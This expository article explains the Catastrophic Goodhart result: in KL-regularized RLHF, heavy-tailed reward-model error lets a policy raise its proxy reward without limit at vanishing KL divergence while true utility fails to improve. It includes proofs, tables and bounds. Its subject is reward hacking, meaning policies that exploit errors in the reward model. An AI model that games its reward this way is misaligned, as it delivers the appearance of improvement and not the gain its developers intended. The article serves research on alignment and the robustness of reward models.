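# Vanishing true gain from KL-regularized optimization when reward error has a Pareto tail

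## What does the result say, and what does it assume?

Catastrophic Goodhart is one way that training an AI model on an imperfect measure can fail. The measured score rises without limit, the model stays almost indistinguishable from the one training began with, and what its developers wanted does not improve. The name refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such models exist in theory if the probability of an error in the measure falls too slowly as the size of the error grows. The simplest case is an error with a power-law or Pareto tail, the pattern familiar from the distribution of wealth, because one can work out most of the quantities by hand.

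### The reward and its error

The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make a language model more useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Third, they optimize the language model against those scores. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

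In reinforcement learning a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions add up to a finished text. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the language model as it stands before the third step. Write $U$ for the proxy reward, the score that training actually raises, and $V$ for the true utility, what the designers want. The error $X$ is whatever separates them:

$$U = V + X.$$

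This equation holds for any reward model, since $X$ is defined as the difference between the model's reward and the true reward. If a reward model overrates long answers, then $X$ tends to be positive on long answers. Kwa and colleagues do assume that some error always remains, because data are limited and human raters have biases.

A policy that chases $U$ alone may drift toward outputs on which the reward model errs in its favor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason why RLHF typically includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The hope is that near the base policy the reward model sees the sort of text it learned from, so that its errors stay small. (Not all training keeps the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) removes it for reasoning tasks, on the ground that it limits exploration, while granting that it stabilizes ordinary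 RLHF.)

### Measuring the distance from the base policy

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ it is the average, over the outputs $y$ that $\pi$ produces, of the log of the ratio between new and old probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the base policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, a plain one with probability 0.99 and a flattering one with probability 0.01, and training changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.10. Then the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is $0.10\ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90\ln(0.90/0.99) \approx 0.230 - 0.086 = 0.144$ nats.

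Now suppose the flattering answer starts with a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 0.01. This is a ten-thousandfold increase, compared with tenfold before, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.082 nats. It is small because its main term is the logarithm of the increase multiplied by the new probability, which is still small, and most of what follows depends on this.

The KL divergence also treats adding and removing outputs differently. It is infinite if $\pi$ gives any probability to an output that $\pi_0$ never produces, but only 0.010 nats if $\pi$ drops the 1% answer altogether.

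There are two usual ways to put KL divergence to work. One is to charge for it, choosing the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the price per nat. If the flattering answer scores 5 points more than the plain one, the move from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the average proxy reward by 0.45. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.144 and the move pays. At $\beta = 5$ the penalty is 0.722 and it does not.

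The other way is to set a KL budget $\varepsilon$ and maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ among policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \varepsilon$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with a separate limit for every prompt. In practice the two approaches overlap, because developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

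### Heavy, light and Pareto tails

$X$ is the error on an output sampled from the base policy. Its upper tail is the probability $P(X > t)$ that the error exceeds a high threshold $t$. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential, so that $e^{\mu t}P(X>t)$ goes to infinity as $t$ grows, for each $\mu > 0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and so is any distribution with an upper bound.

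Nair, Wierman and Zwart show in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that a variable $X$ is heavy-tailed exactly when its moment-generating function $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]$ is infinite for every $s > 0$. Their definition uses a slightly looser limit than that of Kwa and colleagues, but the two differ only for tails that fall irregularly, with stops and starts. Both definitions concern large positive values, so testing the lower tail means applying them to $-X$.

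The running example is the Pareto distribution,

$$P(X > t) = t^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } t \ge 1.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 2$, the error exceeds 10 once in 100 outputs and 1,000 once in a million. An exponential variable with the same mean, 2, exceeds 10 nearly as often, about once in 148 draws, so the two would be easy to confuse in everyday samples. But the exponential variable exceeds 1,000 with probability around $10^{-217}$.

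The mean of the Pareto distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha > 1$, and infinite when $\alpha \le 1$.

Real data seldom follow an exact power all the way down to $t = 1$. A regularly varying tail need only satisfy $P(X > t) = L(t)\,t^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ changes more slowly than any power of $t$, as a constant or a logarithm does. IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution* treats this as the precise meaning of "power law". Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Kwa and colleagues use to illustrate their proof, has such a tail with $\alpha = 3$. Every regularly varying tail is heavy, but some heavy tails, such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, fall faster than any power.

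### The theorem

Suppose that under the base policy the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. Then for any number $M$, however large, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is a policy $\pi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] > M \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) < \varepsilon.$$

If in addition $V$ is light-tailed under the base policy, then along any sequence of such policies whose KL divergence shrinks to zero, the average true utility approaches a level no higher than the base policy's average.

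A policy can achieve an average proxy reward of, for example, a million with a KL divergence from the base policy of only a millionth of a nat. It almost always behaves like the base policy but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score.

Such a policy scores more than $M - \beta\varepsilon$ on the penalized objective, and $M can be arbitrarily large$, so the objective has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post in which the result first appeared, states this conclusion. A larger $\beta$ does not prevent this, since one can always choose a smaller $\varepsilon$. Neither does a tighter KL budget, as long as it is above zero.

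The theorem shows that these policies exist. It does not show that every policy with high proxy reward is like this, or that a training algorithm would find one. Kwa and colleagues say that the low-KL policies are one family among others with high proxy reward, and that the outcome depends on how training unfolds.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimization produces no gain in true utility, not that the outcome is a disaster. The paper shifts the utility scale so that the base model's average is zero, so $V$ going to 0 means that the gain over the base model goes to 0. If the base model's answers were worth 7 out of 10 on average, the new model's answers would be worth about 7 or less. Whether that is harmless depends on how good the base model was.

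### What has to hold

Four conditions carry the argument.

- **The proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy.** Strictly, this is a condition on $U$, and Kwa and colleagues suppose that the errors bring it about. Heavy-tailed error alone is not quite enough: if $V = -X$, the two cancel and $U$ is always zero. It is enough once the lower tail of $V$ is light too. (This step is an addition to the published argument. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[e^{2sU}]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-2sV}]$. If $U$ and $-V$ were both light-tailed, the right-hand side would be finite for some $s > 0$, and $X$ would be light-tailed as well.)
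- **The proxy reward has a finite mean under the base policy.** For Pareto error and a $V$ with finite mean, this requires $\alpha > 1$. With $\alpha \le 1$ the base policy's average proxy reward is already infinite, and there is no proxy gain left to define.
- **True utility is light-tailed under the base policy.** The claim that proxy reward is unbounded does not need this. The claim about true utility does, and it can fail badly without it. A light upper tail stops $V$ from ending up above the base average. To stop it from ending up below, the lower tail has to be light as well.
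- **The reward depends only on the finished text, and the text grows in a predictable way.** When a language model picks a token, the token joins the text and nothing else happens. Kwa and colleagues need this in order to turn a statement about distributions of reward into one about policies, and ordinary RLHF satisfies it.

No real language model meets the first condition exactly. A maximum output length allows only finitely many outputs, so the reward is bounded and therefore light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The theorem is therefore an idealization, and how far it applies depends on how large the reward can get.

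The result does not assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent. The part of the proof about proxy reward uses only the distribution of $U$ under the base policy, and the part about true utility uses only the distribution of $V$, so neither part depends on how $V$ and $X$ are related. Outputs with very large error may be excellent, useless or harmful, but as long as both tails of $V$ are light, the new policy produces them too rarely for their quality to change the average much.

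### From thresholds to KL divergence

Thomas and Kwa first studied a simpler model of optimization in two LessWrong posts from May 2023. In this model, optimization keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$, and a higher $t$ means stronger optimization. The more technical post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that the average true utility of the remaining outputs approaches the average over all outputs as $t$ grows. The proof requires $X$ and $V$ to be independent, $X$ to be subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and the tail of $V$ to be thinner than that of $X$ by more than a linear factor.

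Selection of this kind moves a policy far from the base policy. If the base policy's outputs exceed the threshold with probability $q$, keeping only those outputs gives a policy whose KL divergence from the base is $\ln(1/q)$ nats. This is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, and it grows without limit as the threshold rises. So the 2023 theorem left open whether a KL penalty would have prevented the failure.

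*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, dated 15 May 2024, closed that gap and dropped the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues considered the weakest part of the earlier work. A separate post three days later gave the proofs. Garriga-Alonso joined for the paper, which added experiments on real reward models. The group presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 11 December 2024.

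Theorem 1, the fact about heavy-tailed distributions in general, is the same in the post and the paper, but Theorems 2 and 3 are swapped. In the post, Theorem 2 is the extension to language-model policies and Theorem 3 is the bound on light-tailed utility.

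## How can the proxy reward grow without bound while KL divergence shrinks to zero?

A policy whose outputs always exceed a high reward threshold has a large KL divergence. If its outputs exceed the threshold only occasionally, the KL divergence is much smaller. The gain in average reward is also much smaller, but raising the threshold can make up for this, and under a power law that adds very little KL divergence.

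### Tail reweighting

For a threshold $t$, let $q$ be the probability that the base policy produces an output with $U > t$. To raise this probability to $p$, we multiply the base probability of every output above the threshold by $p/q$ and that of every other output by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The two groups then have total probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so the result is again a policy. Setting $p = q$ gives the base policy, and setting $p = 1$ gives the hard selection of the 2023 posts.

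The KL divergence is easy to compute because the log of the ratio between new and old probability takes only two values. It is $\ln(p/q)$ above the threshold, where the new policy lands with probability $p$, and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ below it, where the new policy lands with probability $1-p$. The average is

$$\mathrm{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If $q = 10^{-8}$ and $p = 0.01$, outputs above the threshold become a million times as likely, and every other output loses 1% of its probability. The KL divergence is 0.128 nats, whereas keeping only the outputs above the threshold would give 18.4 nats.

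This is the smallest KL divergence possible for a policy that exceeds $t$ with probability $p$. Any other such policy also shifts probability among outputs on the same side of the threshold, and by the chain rule for KL divergence, these shifts can only increase the total.

For the proxy gain, note that tail reweighting leaves the two conditional averages $\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>t]$ and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid U\le t]$ as they were, since all outputs on the same side share one factor. Only the weights on the two averages change, from $q$ and $1-q$ to $p$ and $1-p$. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

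$$\text{proxy gain} = (p-q)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid U\le t]\bigr).$$

When $p$ is small and $q$ is far smaller, the KL divergence is about $p\,(\ln(p/q) - 1)$ and the proxy gain is about $p\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>t]$. Both are proportional to $p$, apart from the $p$ inside the logarithm. Whether the proxy gain can grow while the KL divergence shrinks therefore depends on how fast the average above the threshold grows compared with $\ln(p/q)$, which is roughly the KL divergence per unit of probability moved.

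### The average above a high threshold

For an exact Pareto tail, Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, give the formula

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>t] = \frac{\alpha t}{\alpha-1} \qquad (\alpha > 1).$$

The average score of outputs above a threshold is proportional to the threshold. With $\alpha = 2$, outputs that score above 100 average 200, and those that score above a million average two million. This happens because the part of a Pareto tail above $t$ is again a Pareto distribution with the same index, starting at $t$ instead of at 1. By contrast, the values above 100 of an exponential variable with mean 2 average only 102.

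If the tail is merely regularly varying, the formula still holds in the limit of large $t$. To see this, split the average into the threshold and the average excess over it:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>t] = t + \frac{1}{P(U>t)}\int_t^\infty P(U>x)\,dx.$$

A theorem of the mathematician Jovan Karamata deals with the integral. In the version that *An extension of the class of regularly varying functions* (2014) gives, a regularly varying tail with $\alpha > 1$ satisfies

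$$\frac{t\,P(U>t)}{\int_t^\infty P(U>x)\,dx} \longrightarrow \alpha - 1.$$

So the average excess approaches $t/(\alpha-1)$, and adding $t$ gives $\alpha t/(\alpha-1)$ again.

The formula holds because the tail is $L(x)\,x^{-\alpha}$, and nearly all of the integral comes from values of $x$ between $t$ and a moderate multiple of $t$. Once $t$ is large, $L$ barely changes over that range, so we can treat it as a constant, take it outside the integral, and integrate the power by itself. The approximation can be good even at moderate $t$. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average of the values above 10 is 15.09, and the formula gives 15.

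Conversely, if the ratio converges to a positive constant, the tail must be regularly varying. So only power laws, in this broad sense, have an average that grows in proportion to the threshold by a factor above 1.

These formulas concern the proxy reward $U$, while the Pareto assumption concerns the error $X$. The tails of $U$ and $X$ agree asymptotically if both tails of $V$ are light, whether or not $V$ and $X$ are independent. (The following argument adds to the published one.) For any small $\delta > 0$, $U$ can exceed $t$ only if $X > (1-\delta)t$ or $V > \delta t$. Conversely, $X > (1+\delta)t$ implies $U > t$ unless $V < -\delta t$. Both events involving $V$ have exponentially small probability, which is negligible next to a power of $t$. So in the limit, $P(U>t)$ lies between $(1+\delta)^{-\alpha}$ and $(1-\delta)^{-\alpha}$ times $P(X>t)$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small,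 the ratio of the two tails goes to 1, and $U$ has the same tail index as $X$.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Kwa and colleagues use tail reweighting with $p = c/t$, where $c$ is a positive constant, and let $t$ go to infinity. They shift the reward so that its average under the base policy is zero. Their proof covers every heavy tail with a finite mean, so they cannot use Karamata's theorem and use cruder bounds instead.

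Start with the reward. The outputs above the threshold average more than $t$. The rest average less than zero, because the two groups together average exactly zero. The difference between the averages is therefore more than $t$, and once $p$ exceeds $q$,

$$\text{proxy gain} > \Bigl(\frac{c}{t} - q\Bigr)t = c - tq.$$

The finite mean enters here. Outputs above $t$ contribute at least $tq$ to the mean of the positive rewards. If that mean is finite, the contribution from beyond $t$ must shrink to zero as $t$ grows, and $tq$ shrinks with it. In the limit the gain is at least $c$. (With a Pareto tail and $\alpha = 1/2$, by contrast, $tq = \sqrt{t}$, and the bound is useless.)

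Now the KL divergence. Its second term, $(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, goes to zero because $p$ and $q$ both do. The first term is

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{q} \le \frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{q},$$

since $c/t$ is below 1 for large $t$. This is where the proof needs the heavy tail. By definition, $e^{at}q$ goes to infinity for every $a > 0$, so eventually $q > e^{-at}$ and $\ln(1/q) < at$. The cost is then below $\frac{c}{t}\cdot at = ac$. As $a$ can be any positive number, the KL divergence goes to zero.

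To prove the theorem for a given $M$ and $\varepsilon$, choose $c$ larger than $M$ and then raise $t$ until the KL divergence is below $\varepsilon$ and the average reward is above $M$. The proof also works under the looser definition of a heavy tail, which requires only that the moment-generating function be infinite at every positive argument. That definition guarantees $q > e^{-at}$ at some arbitrarily large thresholds rather than at all large thresholds, but the proof needs only one suitable threshold.

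Nothing here requires a power law. If $q = e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, the bound on the cost is $c/\sqrt{t}$, which also goes to zero, only more slowly. Zhang and colleagues give an example with tails of this kind, $e^{-x^\theta}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. A procedure draws $n$ values and picks one of them, taking the largest with probability $c/\ln n$ and otherwise choosing at random. As $n$ grows, the average of the chosen value goes to infinity. The mutual information between the choice and the values, which is itself a KL divergence, stays bounded. If the probability of taking the largest falls slightly faster than $1/\ln n$, the mutual information goes to zero and the average still diverges. (This last step is an addition to their example.)

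With a Pareto tail one can replace the bounds by actual values. The cost is close to $\frac{c}{t}\bigl((\alpha-1)\ln t + \ln c - 1\bigr)$, so for $\alpha = 2$ and large $t$ the bound $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{q}$ is about twice the true figure. The proxy gain approaches

$$\frac{c}{t}\cdot\frac{\alpha t}{\alpha-1} = \frac{c\,\alpha}{\alpha-1}.$$

This limit is finite for any fixed $c$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $c = 1$, the proxy gain approaches 2 as the threshold $t$ increases, while the KL divergence falls toward zero, reaching 0.0000128 nats at $t = 10^6$. For the proxy reward to grow without bound, $c$ has to grow as well.

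The paper's appendix contains a small error on this point. A figure there illustrates the construction for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and $p = 1/t^{0.8}$, and its caption adds that $p = 1/t$ would make the average reward converge to 1. But this distribution has $\alpha = 3$ and a base average of zero, so with $c = 1$ the limit is $3/2$. A direct calculation at $t = 100$ gives an average of 1.4999 and a KL divergence of 0.081 nats. The limit would be 1 if every output above the threshold scored exactly $t$, but their average score is about $1.5t$. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which only needs the limit to be at least $c$.

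### One sequence that does both

The simplest way to let $c$ grow is to make it a power of $t$. Set

$$p = t^{-s}, \qquad 0 < s < 1,$$

which amounts to $c = t^{1-s}$. The choice in the paper's figure is $s = 0.8$. For a regularly varying tail with index $\alpha > 1$,

$$\text{proxy gain} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,t^{1-s}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx (\alpha - s)\,t^{-s}\ln t.$$

The first formula is $p$ times Karamata's average. The second comes from $p\ln(p/q)$. Since $q = L(t)\,t^{-\alpha}$, the logarithm is $(\alpha-s)\ln t - \ln L(t)$, and $\ln L(t)$ becomes negligible next to $\ln t$. As $t$ goes to infinity, the gain goes to infinity because $s < 1$, and the KL divergence goes to zero because $s > 0$.

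If $U$ is exactly Pareto with $\alpha = 2$, and $s = 1/2$, then $q = t^{-2}$ and the proxy gain is exactly $(p-q)\cdot 2t^2/(t+1)$.

| Threshold $t$ | Base tail probability $q$ | Raised probability $p$ | Proxy gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.596 |
| $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.01 | 200 | 0.128 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.0197 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 0.00266 |
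| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.000001 | 2,000,000 | 0.00004 |

The threshold in the $10^{12}$ row is a million times higher than in the $10^6$ row, so the outputs above it score a million times as much. They are also $10^{12}$ times rarer under the base policy, but KL divergence depends on rarity only through $\ln(1/q)$, which merely doubles, from 27.6 to 55.3. The policy can therefore produce them a thousand times less often, so that its KL divergence falls almost 500-fold while its proxy gain still rises a thousandfold.

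With a Pareto tail, the proxy reward gained per unit of probability moved above a threshold $t$ grows in proportion to $t$, while the KL divergence per unit grows only in proportion to $\ln t$. With an exponential tail, the KL divergence per unit also grows in proportion to $t$, so raising the threshold does not increase the reward per nat.

The table also illustrates the earlier point about larger penalties. With a penalty coefficient of 10,000 per nat, the policy with $t = 10^4$ incurs a penalty of 1,282, which exceeds its gain of 200. With $t = 10^6$, the penalty falls to 197 and the gain rises to 2,000.

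The choice of $s$ trades high reward against low KL divergence. At $t = 10^{12}$ and $\alpha = 2$, taking $s = 0.9$ gives a KL divergence of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ nats, but a proxy gain of only 32. With $s = 0.1$, the gain is about 126 billion, but the KL divergence is 3.25 nats, which is not small. The KL divergence still shrinks to zero for small $s$, but the threshold $t$ has to be enormous. The expression $(\alpha-s)\,t^{-s}\ln t$ rises until $t = e^{1/s}$ and then falls. This turning point is about 7 for $s = 1/2$ and about 22,000 for $s = 0.1$.

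With $\alpha = 2$, tail reweighting achieves the earlier example's average proxy reward of a million at a KL divergence of a millionth of a nat when the threshold is about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$. The new policy exceeds that threshold roughly once in 43 million outputs.

### From rewards to text

So far the construction has changed the probabilities of whole outputs, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the construction to token-by-token choices.

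Kwa and colleagues first reweight finished texts, multiplying each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of texts is the sum of two parts. One is the KL divergence between the distributions of rewards, which can be made small by Theorem 1. The other measures how much the relative probabilities of texts with equal reward have changed, and it is zero because those texts share the same factor. The policy then gives each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution, given the tokens so far. Kwa and colleagues average the policy's KL divergence over the tokens of a text instead of summing it, so the result cannot exceed the KL divergence for whole texts.

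It is possible to write this policy down. (The formula is an addition to the published proof.) Let $r$ be the probability that the base policy, continuing from the text so far, ends up above the threshold, and define

$$W(r) = \frac{1-p}{1-q} + r\left(\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}\right).$$

If a token changes this probability from $r$ to $r'$, the new policy multiplies the token's base probability by $W(r')/W(r)$.

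In the row of the table with $t = 10^4$, the probability of a high score at the start is $r = q = 10^{-8}$, and $W = 1$. A first token that rules out a high score loses 1% of its probability. One that raises $r$ tenfold, to $10^{-7}$, gains 9%, and one that raises $r$ to $10^{-4}$ becomes about 101 times as likely. The new policy thus departs strongly from the base policy only where the text so far makes a very high score unusually likely, and few texts reach such a point.

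### Earlier results in finance, and infinite averages

The same effect appeared in finance well before 2024. Analysts who distrust a probability model of losses often consider other models within a small KL divergence of it.

Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, asked which model with a given higher average is closest to a Pareto model in KL divergence. The usual answer is exponential tilting: multiply the probability of each value $x$ by $e^{\lambda x}$ for some $\lambda > 0$ and rescale. With a Pareto tail, the total is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so rescaling is impossible. Dey and Juneja therefore cut the distribution off at a high value, tilted the rest to reach the required average, and let the cut-off go to infinity. Both $\lambda$ and the KL divergence went to zero, so no closest model exists. This matches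 the proof with fixed $c$, where a fixed gain requires arbitrarily little KL divergence, though the tilted distributions look different from the reweighted ones. Dey and Juneja considered such solutions unrepresentative of many applications and proposed a different divergence.

*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves a stronger result. If the base distribution has a power-law tail, every KL budget, however small, allows distributions with an infinite average. Let $f$ be the base density. Under a mild regularity condition, a new distribution has finite KL divergence from the base exactly when its average of $-\ln f(U)$ is finite. For a power law, $-\ln f(U)$ grows like $\ln U$, which is where the logarithm comes from. The new distribution therefore needs only a finite average of $\ln U$, a far weaker condition than a finite average of $U$. For an exponential base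 distribution, $-\ln f(U)$ grows like $U$, so the KL divergence is finite exactly when the average of $U$ is finite. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) adds that every KL budget around a power law, however small, includes power laws with a smaller tail index.

In the running example, the proxy reward is Pareto with $\alpha = 2$ under the base policy. A policy under which it is Pareto with index 1 has an infinite average proxy reward. (This calculation is also an addition to the paper.) The ratio of the new density to the old at reward $x$ is $x/2$, and $\ln x$ averages 1 under the new policy, so the KL divergence is $1 - \ln 2$, or about 0.307 nats. A mixture that uses the new policy for a random 1% of outputs and the base policy for the other 99% meets a tighter budget. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture is at most 0.0031 nats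 from the base policy, and its average proxy reward is still infinite.

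## Why does the true gain vanish, and when does it not?

Tail reweighting depends only on the proxy reward, so any guarantee about $V$ must come from the KL divergence. A policy with very small KL divergence from the base policy cannot raise the average of a light-tailed quantity by much, whichever reward it was optimized for.

### A bound on the true gain

Kwa and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that if $V$ is light-tailed under the base policy, then a limit on KL divergence also limits the average of $V$, and the true gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does. To prove this, they look for the distribution that reaches a given average of $V$ at the smallest KL divergence. Using Lagrange multipliers, they find that this distribution is the base policy exponentially tilted by $e^{\lambda V}$. They argue that the tilted average is finite when the tail is light. The tilted distribution equals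 the base policy at a KL divergence of zero, so by continuity the average of $V$ must return to its base value as the KL divergence goes to zero.

This argument has two gaps. With a light tail, tilting is guaranteed to work only for small enough $\lambda$, so it may not reach every average. For example, if $V$ has a density proportional to $e^{-v}/v^3$ for $v \ge 1$, no tilting gives an average above 2. The continuity step also assumes what needs proof. Distributions with zero KL divergence coincide for heavy tails too, yet with heavy tails the averages need not converge as the KL divergence goes to zero.

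A cleaner proof starts from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $g$ of the output,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{g}].$$

If the last term is infinite, the inequality holds trivially. If it is finite, let $\nu$ be the base policy $\pi_0$ tilted by $e^g$. By the definition of KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^g]$. The inequality follows because the left side cannot be negative.

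Now take $g = \lambda(V - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the base policy's average true utility, and divide by $\lambda$:

$$\text{true gain} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{\lambda(V-\mu)}\bigr],$$

for every $\lambda > 0$. If the upper tail of $V$ is light, in the sense that its moment-generating function is finite at some positive argument, then $\psi(\lambda)$ is finite for small $\lambda$. Moreover, $\psi(\lambda)/\lambda$ goes to zero with $\lambda$, because $V - \mu$ averages zero. To keep the true gain below 0.01, choose $\lambda$ so small that $\psi(\lambda)/\lambda < 0.005$. Every policy with a KL divergence below $0.005\lambda$ then satisfies the limit. If the tail is heavy, $\psi(\lambda)$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$ and the bound is empty.

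The argument is standard in learning theory. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a general version that needs a condition on only one tail.

### How tight the bound is

The bound becomes explicit when $V$ is sub-Gaussian, which means that $\psi(\lambda) \le \sigma^2\lambda^2/2$ for every $\lambda$, positive or negative. A normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality. So does any $V$ confined to an interval of width $2\sigma$, though usually with room to spare. The right-hand side is then at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + \sigma^2\lambda/2$. This is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

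$$|\text{true gain}| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The absolute value is justified because the sub-Gaussian condition covers both tails. *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022) gives much the same proof in a few lines.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applied this inequality to the reward that training optimizes, to explain why measured reward in experiments grows roughly like the square root of KL divergence. A heavy-tailed proxy reward rules out that use. But the inequality holds for any function of the output, so one can apply it to $V$ directly and leave the proxy reward out of it. (Mroueh also carries the bound over from the proxy to the true reward, but by a route that assumes a sub-Gaussian proxy.)

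The earlier table uses $\alpha = 2$ and $p = t^{-1/2}$. If $V$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, the true gain is at most 0.51 at $t = 10^4$, 0.20 at $t = 10^6$, 0.073 at $t = 10^8$ and 0.009 at $t = 10^{12}$, where the proxy gain is two million. If $V$ is a human rating from 0 to 10, it is always sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 5$, so the average rating can move by at most 0.045 points at $t = 10^{12}$.

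No better bound is possible from $\sigma$ and the KL divergence alone. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the optimal policy attains the square-root bound when the reward is normally distributed. A policy trained on $V$ itself could therefore reach the bound, but policies trained on a flawed proxy usually fall far short of it.

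The inequality concerns the KL divergence between distributions of whole texts, while Kwa and colleagues average over tokens. For tail-reweighted policies both quantities go to zero, so the difference does no harm. For other policies it can matter. If texts have up to 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 nats per token allows up to 1 nat per text, and hence a true gain of up to $1.4\sigma$. (This caveat is an addition to the published argument.)

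### Strong dependence on the error

The bound assumes nothing about how $V$ and $X$ are related. Two examples, which are additions to the published work, show what this means.

Let the error be Pareto with $\alpha = 2$ and let $V = \ln X$, so that the outputs with the largest errors are also the best ones. The proxy reward $X + \ln X$ rises with $X$, so tail reweighting amounts to choosing a threshold $x$ for the error. The variable $\ln X$ has an exponential distribution, and outputs above the threshold average exactly $\ln x$ more true utility than the base policy's outputs. Someone who kept only those outputs could raise true utility without limit. But tail reweighting gives them only the probability $p$, so that

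$$\text{true gain} = \frac{p-q}{1-q}\,\ln x.$$

With $p = x^{-1/2}$ this goes to zero, since a logarithm grows more slowly than any power.

Now let $V = -\ln X$, so that the outputs with the largest errors have the lowest true utility. The proxy reward $X - \ln X$ still rises with $X$, the policies are the same, and true utility falls by exactly as much as it rose before. This loss also vanishes. In both examples the error completely determines $V$, so the two are as far from independent as possible.

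The tail of $\ln X$ is exponential, which is too heavy for the sub-Gaussian formula. Mroueh gives a version for such tails, with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For $\ln X$ with $\alpha = 2$, this formula is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2} + \mathrm{KL}/2$. At $x = 10^4$ it gives 0.32, while the actual gain is 0.092.

### One tail or two

The first bound above limits only how far $V$ can rise. Applying the inequality to $-V$ limits how far $V$ can fall, but this requires $V$ to have a light lower tail.

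Without that condition, the outcome can be much worse than no gain. (The examples here are again additions.) Let $V = -X/2$, with $X$ Pareto and $\alpha = 2$ as before. Then $V$ never exceeds $-1/2$, so its upper tail is as light as possible. The proxy reward is $U = X/2$, which is heavy-tailed. Tail reweighting raises $U$ without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero, and since $V = -U$, true utility falls by the same amount.

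| Threshold $x$ on the error | KL divergence (nats) | True gain if $V = \ln X$ | True gain if $V = -X/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 0.596 | 0.46 | −9.9 |
| $10^4$ | 0.128 | 0.092 | −100 |
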